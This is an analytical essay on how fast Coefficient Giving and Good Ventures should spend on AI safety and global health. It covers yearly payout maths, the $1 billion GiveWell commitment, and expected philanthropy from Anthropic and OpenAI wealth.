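The shorter the timeline, the more a fund can spend each year. Karnofsky calculated in 2023 that a fund earning a 5% return could pay out about 8% of its starting value every year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. He did not think that difference was huge, but it is at shorter horizons, where the same fund could pay out about 13% a year for ten years or 23% for five.

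Nobody knows the date, so it may be more realistic to use a yearly probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI safety grants stop being useful, either because a catastrophe has happened or because someone has solved the problem. If the returns to grants are logarithmic and opportunities are equally good every year, a donor does best by spending 10% of the remaining fund each year, whatever the fund earns on its investments. If the yearly chance is 20%, the best spending rate is 20%.

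Growth in the field is a reason to spend more slowly at first. If the field can absorb 5% more money each year without a fall in marginal cost-effectiveness, the best spending rate at a 10% yearly risk drops from 10% to 5.5%. With the 50% annual growth that Open Philanthropy estimated in 2024, and a 5% return, spending should rise by about 42% a year for as long as the growth lasts. Even a donor with short timelines would then save part of the fund for the next few years, when the field will be larger. Oehlsen's totals rose by 109% in 2025 and are on course to rise by at least 185% in 2026. Increases this steep make sense if earlier spending was too low, as Berger said it was for technical safety, or if the expected deadline has moved closer.

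These sums leave out the fact that grants help the field grow. Berger's example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy first gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a student side project, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. A larger grant in 2025 could not have replaced those six years of growth. Oehlsen similarly argues that organisations in general need time to hire and plan, so money they get now is worth more than money in two years.

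Oehlsen says staff time is still the main limit on how fast Coefficient Giving can spend. Bigger grants and quicker approvals let each grantmaker move more money but leave less time to catch mistakes. Hiring is also unusually hard, because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies and consider those jobs about as useful.

### Saving money to buy AI labour

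AI itself may loosen the limit on staff. If AI systems become able to do good safety research, a donor could buy a great deal of it in a few months without hiring anyone, and the systems might be far better than today's researchers. A donor who had already spent everything could not do this. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss why spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable during an "intelligence explosion," a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

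The forum discussion *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that by the time the savings have grown, humanity will either have lost or be winning and have plenty of money, and in both cases a donor's best chances to make a difference will have passed. Investing in AI companies to grow the fund could also speed up the danger. This argument is persuasive if the only question is whether humanity survives. But MacAskill and Taylor are also concerned with problems beyond an AI takeover, and a surviving donor might still be able to do a lot about those.

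Using a reserve well also depends on knowing what to ask the AI systems to do and how to check their answers, which requires people and institutions to be in place beforehand. Berger noted in March 2026 that a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety is still far from an actual funding plan. This favours spending on preparation now while keeping some money back, though no one at Coefficient Giving has published a figure for how much to keep.

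Economic modelling of a related choice also supports starting early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety, more heavily at the start, cuts the chance to 51% in the main scenario. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Under the spending rules Gan tested, committing to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the research also makes AI more capable.

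That result weakens the argument for waiting to learn more. But Good Ventures can't derive a spending rate from it, because a lab can redirect computing power immediately, while a foundation has to find people to fund and earns a return on the money it hasn't spent.

### Too slow or too fast

Some donors still think the large funders leave gaps. *we need unhobbled donors* calls on individuals and small grantmakers to give quickly and start neglected projects that the biggest funders won't. Its author is confident that donors should give early but less sure about what existing funders are doing. Coefficient Giving's 12-day grant and its call for founders address part of this complaint, but they don't help projects that its staff have no time to examine or that Good Ventures declines to fund.

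The best evidence for the opposite worry comes from FTX. Grantees had made plans around the Future Fund's promises, and then the money never arrived or they had to give it back. Plentiful money had also lowered standards at Open Philanthropy, which helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, and later asked the owner to sell it. In his 2024 letter, Berger regretted not objecting to the purchase, because it harmed other people's reputations. But he did not think it a big problem in itself that the grant fell below the later bar. He argued that if a funder's expected money halves and none of its past grants fall below the new bar, it wasn't spending aggressively enough before.

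That is a fair defence of taking risks, but it doesn't protect organisations that expand while relying on one funder. Oehlsen's answer is to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, and to prioritise impact over the amount of money moved. Multi-year commitments also help grantees.

A crash in the value of AI companies would test both. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) argues that a crash would shrink budgets for scrutinising AI just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. One of the people Chen consulted suggested that the loss might matter less, because money for AI safety would be worth much less after a crash. Who is right depends on the cause of the crash. If AI progress had stalled, the deadline would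 be later and a smaller fund would have more time. But if the models were still improving and investors had simply overpaid, the danger would be as close as before, and a donor who had waited would have less money to address it.

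## Spending early because more money is expected

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July 2026 it raised the sum to $1 billion, almost as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. In the same seven months its bar for global health and wellbeing fell from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. Berger and his colleague Otis Reid explained both decisions. Their main reason for the second was that they now expected far more money to arrive later from both Good Ventures and other donors.

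### From $175 million to $1 billion

The December increase happened because Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), and because the foundation wanted to give faster. But the bar fell only slightly, from about 2,100x, because newer programmes on economic growth and lead poisoning had found enough strong grants to use much of the extra money.

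Berger and Reid had also come to think better of GiveWell's grants. In 2025 the two organisations compared their estimates for a sample of each other's grants. The estimates for GiveWell's grants were close, but Coefficient Giving rated its own grants roughly three times as highly as GiveWell did. Many of those grants pay for research or policy work that will probably fail but could do a great deal of good, and GiveWell is more sceptical of such work. Berger and Reid gave the two views equal weight, which raised the correction they use to compare the two sets of estimates from 1.18 to 1.6. They also concluded that 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come from better health, up from 50%, and they value health more highly than GiveWell does. Together, these changes made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. If GiveWell's researchers are right about the riskier grants, the correction is still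 too small and GiveWell should get more.

The change in July was much larger. To halve the bar, funding must double if returns are logarithmic, or rise more than sixfold on the flatter curve for GiveWell's recommendations. Berger and Reid wrote that their expectations had "shifted a lot in just a few months."

GiveWell's own threshold has fallen less. Earlier in 2026, the charity lowered it from eight times its cash-transfer benchmark to six. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the charity made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. The 2021 returns curve predicts that multiplying funding by 2.4 would reduce the good done by the last dollar by about 28%, from 8 to 5.8 times the benchmark, which is close to the new threshold.

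By Coefficient Giving's conversion, its new bar of 1,000x is only 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, so GiveWell's weakest grants are still about a third better than the weakest Coefficient Giving would make elsewhere. On the same curve, GiveWell would have to grant around $1.9 billion a year to close the gap, and more if its growing research staff keep finding better grants. Berger and Reid said that if GiveWell didn't lower its threshold further, they would consider raising their own bar or moving more money to GiveWell.

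They also chose GiveWell because it could take a large sum without much work by Coefficient Giving's staff, and because delivering vaccines or bednets is easier to expand than advocacy or science. They didn't list the American foreign aid cuts of 2025 as a reason, although the cuts have left more good programmes without funding. About $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to needs the cuts created.

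### Smoothing the total

If other donors pay for similar programmes, a funder that wants its last dollar to do equal good every year has to spread the combined money across the years, not just its own. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) applies this to donors whose wealth is still tied up in shares they can't sell. Because Good Ventures can spend now, it should give more before those donors start giving and less afterwards.

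In a two-year example with invented figures and no investment returns, a funder has $2 billion and other donors give $0.4 billion a year. To keep the field's total funding even, the funder spends $1 billion each year, which brings the total to $1.4 billion a year. If the funder instead expects other donors to give $1.4 billion in the second year, the combined total for both years rises to $3.8 billion, or $1.9 billion a year. The funder then spends $1.5 billion in the first year and keeps $0.5 billion for the second.

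If the extra billion never comes, the field gets $1.9 billion this year and only $0.9 billion next year. With the exponent of 0.375 from the 2021 curve, next year's last dollar does (1.9 ÷ 0.9)^0.375, or about 1.32, times as much good as this year's, so saving more would have been better. But the two years together produce only about 1.6% less good than an even split would have, because most of the money still pays for grants well above the margin. The error is more serious if the field has logarithmic returns, because next year's last dollar would then do more than twice as much good as this year's.

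The other half of the argument is that money spent in 2026 could help health charities expand in time to use much larger sums in 2028. Oehlsen makes a similar argument about capacity in AI safety. GiveWell itself has grown from 38 researchers to 79 in two years. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for "Launchpad Funds", each with one manager responsible for solving a particular problem. It offered up to $10 million to develop an idea and $10–50 million or more to start operating. It favours funds that could eventually absorb at least $100 million from other donors.

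Building the charities' capacity strengthens the case for spending early only if the later money comes. If it doesn't, early spending meant only to smooth funding would leave the charities with a good year followed by a lean one. If they have also expanded, they may no longer be able to afford their staff and commitments, a risk the two-year sums don't include.

### Transformative AI and the funders' preference

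The approach of transformative AI is the main reason for urgency in the AI programme, but Berger and Reid gave AI as a secondary reason for the surge in health giving. If people manage the technology safely, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less philanthropy. Money saved to buy bednets in 2045 might then do little good.

A yearly chance that the need disappears works like a negative return on savings. If a fund earns 5% and there is a 5% chance each year that AI makes health aid unnecessary, the two roughly cancel (1.05 × 0.95 is just under 1). Any further reason to act early, such as opportunities that are already getting worse, then makes spending now the better choice. A catastrophe would reduce the value of savings just as a boom would.

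The argument holds only if the new wealth soon reaches the people who now depend on aid. The world can become much richer while families in the Democratic Republic of the Congo still can't get their children vaccinated. Berger and Reid called the implications for health giving "more nuanced" than those for AI work, and asked for research proposals on the subject. Their own timelines also differ, but they didn't say what they are.

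Their third reason was that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster. Staff had resisted this to some extent while they thought the money would do more good later. Once they expected more money, they had less reason to resist, so they deferred more to the funders. This makes it hard to tell how much of the $825 million increase came from Berger's analysis. The size and timing of the increase fit the new expectations, but the foundation was already pushing for faster spending in December.

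Berger also thinks GiveWell's safe, well-evidenced grants have some extra value alongside Coefficient Giving's riskier ones, as a hedge against being wrong about how to do good, but Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness estimates already capture this. Berger calls the extra value modest, and the decision doesn't depend on it.

### How much Coefficient Giving gives in a year

Published figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile. The organisation directed a little over $1 billion in 2025. In June 2026 BusinessDay reported on an interview in which Berger said he expected giving to grow by half in 2026 and again in 2027, which implies about $1.5 billion and then $2.3 billion. The December announcement suggests a similar plan, since $175 million was to be a little over 10% of the year's giving.

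Adding $825 million for GiveWell to that plan brings the 2026 total to roughly $2.4 billion. Yet Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion. GiveWell's $1 billion and the more than $1 billion Oehlsen expected for AI safety would leave none of that for farm animals, economic growth or scientific research. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had already spent more than twice as much as last year. If he meant the whole of 2025, the 2026 total had passed $2 billion by the end of August.

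The most likely explanation is that some figures count commitments and others count payments. Several of the large AI grants run for two or three years. GiveWell may also take time to pass its money on. If it makes $1 billion of grants in 2026 and other donors give it about $300 million, as they did in 2024, it will have roughly $300 million left for later years. So $2 billion may be about right for payments in 2026, while new commitments come to at least several hundred million dollars more.

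### What the AI fortunes might give

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe supplied the best-known estimate of the coming money in a May 2026 essay. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion. If they give away 10% a year, that is $37 billion. Berger discussed the estimate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, two weeks before the $1 billion announcement. (Coefficient Giving helps to fund the magazine.)

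Berger considered the figures reasonable as orders of magnitude and rounded them to $400 billion and $40 billion a year. But he said the actual amounts could be much higher or lower, depending on the value of two companies and how soon donors start giving. He compared $40 billion with about five Gates Foundations and with the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, though it would add less than 10% to American charitable giving. He also expected well under half of the money to follow the advice of organisations like his own, since the OpenAI Foundation holds roughly half of it and will make its own decisions. He concluded that donors with cash in hand "should probably try to spend faster."

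Reich was more doubtful about the 10%. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave only about 1–1.5% a year. At 1.5%, giving from $400 billion would be $6 billion a year. He worried especially about donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted an average of 15–20% but pointed out that some accounts could still pay out nothing for decades. He also said the estimate might be too low, because people who believe AI will soon bring abundance have a strong reason to give before it does.

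Anthropic, the first of the two companies, has since gone public. It offered its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised about $93.5 billion, and a private sale to other companies raised another $26 billion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. A month earlier the company had promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that it also matches employees' donations and that about half of its staff take part.

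Little of this is cash yet. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of shares in the offering, and many employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027. The fund will choose its own causes, and Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one of them.

OpenAI has not set a date for going public. In August, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company's finance chief had told staff it would list in 2027 or sooner. According to *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out 2026 in September because of unfinished safety work, and on 18 November he repeated only that OpenAI would list at some point. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, which Olson valued at about $130 billion, is therefore harder to turn into grants than Anthropic's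 shares will be.

### If the shares fall

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading, rose to $114.99 and fell back to about $95 by the afternoon. The founders' pledge was therefore worth $155 billion at the peak and $128 billion a few hours later. Open Philanthropy has misjudged another donor's volatile fortune before, when it greatly overestimated how much Bankman-Fried's separate fund would give to reduce catastrophic risks.

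Coefficient Giving accepts that the expected money is the product of three uncertain quantities: the value of the shares, the portion that owners will soon give away, and the portion of those gifts that will go to global health and wellbeing. It replies that the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and that it can adjust later.

The two risks don't cancel, because saving a dollar gains more if next year is lean than it loses if next year is rich. If the extra money in the two-year example is equally likely to be zero or $2 billion, its expected value is still $1 billion, but the funder does best by spending about $1.33 billion now rather than $1.5 billion. The uncertainty therefore removes about a third of the speed-up. Good Ventures also has decades to adjust, which makes a mistake less serious than in a two-year plan. Berger and Reid call the $1 billion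 a "one-off surge," so they haven't promised to keep it up.

The funders' dependence on the same source is more worrying. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving didn't name the volatile assets behind its expectations, but Anthropic's shares are very probably among them. A fall in AI stocks could therefore reduce Good Ventures' giving, the new donors' giving and GiveWell's income at the same time. The money will be plentiful if AI transforms the world economy, which is when poor countries will need it least. If AI disappoints, they will still need help but the expected donors won't have the money, so savings held in other assets would be most valuable then.

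GiveWell is especially exposed because Coefficient Giving's commitment is about as large as all the grants GiveWell expects to make in 2026. If Coefficient Giving's funding bar rises, it could cut GiveWell's share sharply, as it did in 2022 and 2023. Berger and Reid warned that they might become a much larger or much smaller funder of GiveWell's recommendations. Coefficient Giving says it wants health charities to depend less on any single funder, and it designed the Launchpad Funds to have several donors. The funds may reduce that dependence in a few years, but for now the surge in spending increases it.

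The common source also creates a conflict of interest for AI safety. TNW pointed out that the next round of money for scrutinising AI companies will come from shares in those companies. A safety group that uncovers a serious fault at Anthropic could reduce its own future funding. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said his organisation has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between the AI companies. In 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the money available for grants still depends on their value. Donors with no AI shares would be a better safeguard, and Coefficient Giving has been looking for them.

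The last objection is that the extra grants are weaker. Coefficient Giving concedes this and considers it partly rational for other donors to move their money elsewhere, but asks them not to overreact. Some donors had held back after Berger's 2021 announcement, so this time Coefficient Giving said in the announcement itself that others should keep giving, because the need is still large and money given now builds capacity for later. GiveWell estimates that its lower threshold will allow only about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made, and it rates most of its programmes well above the threshold, so the average grant will weaken less than the marginal one. Spending quickly also risks passing over small charities with promising but untested ideas, because GiveWell's researchers are now looking for larger grants, which these charities can rarely use.
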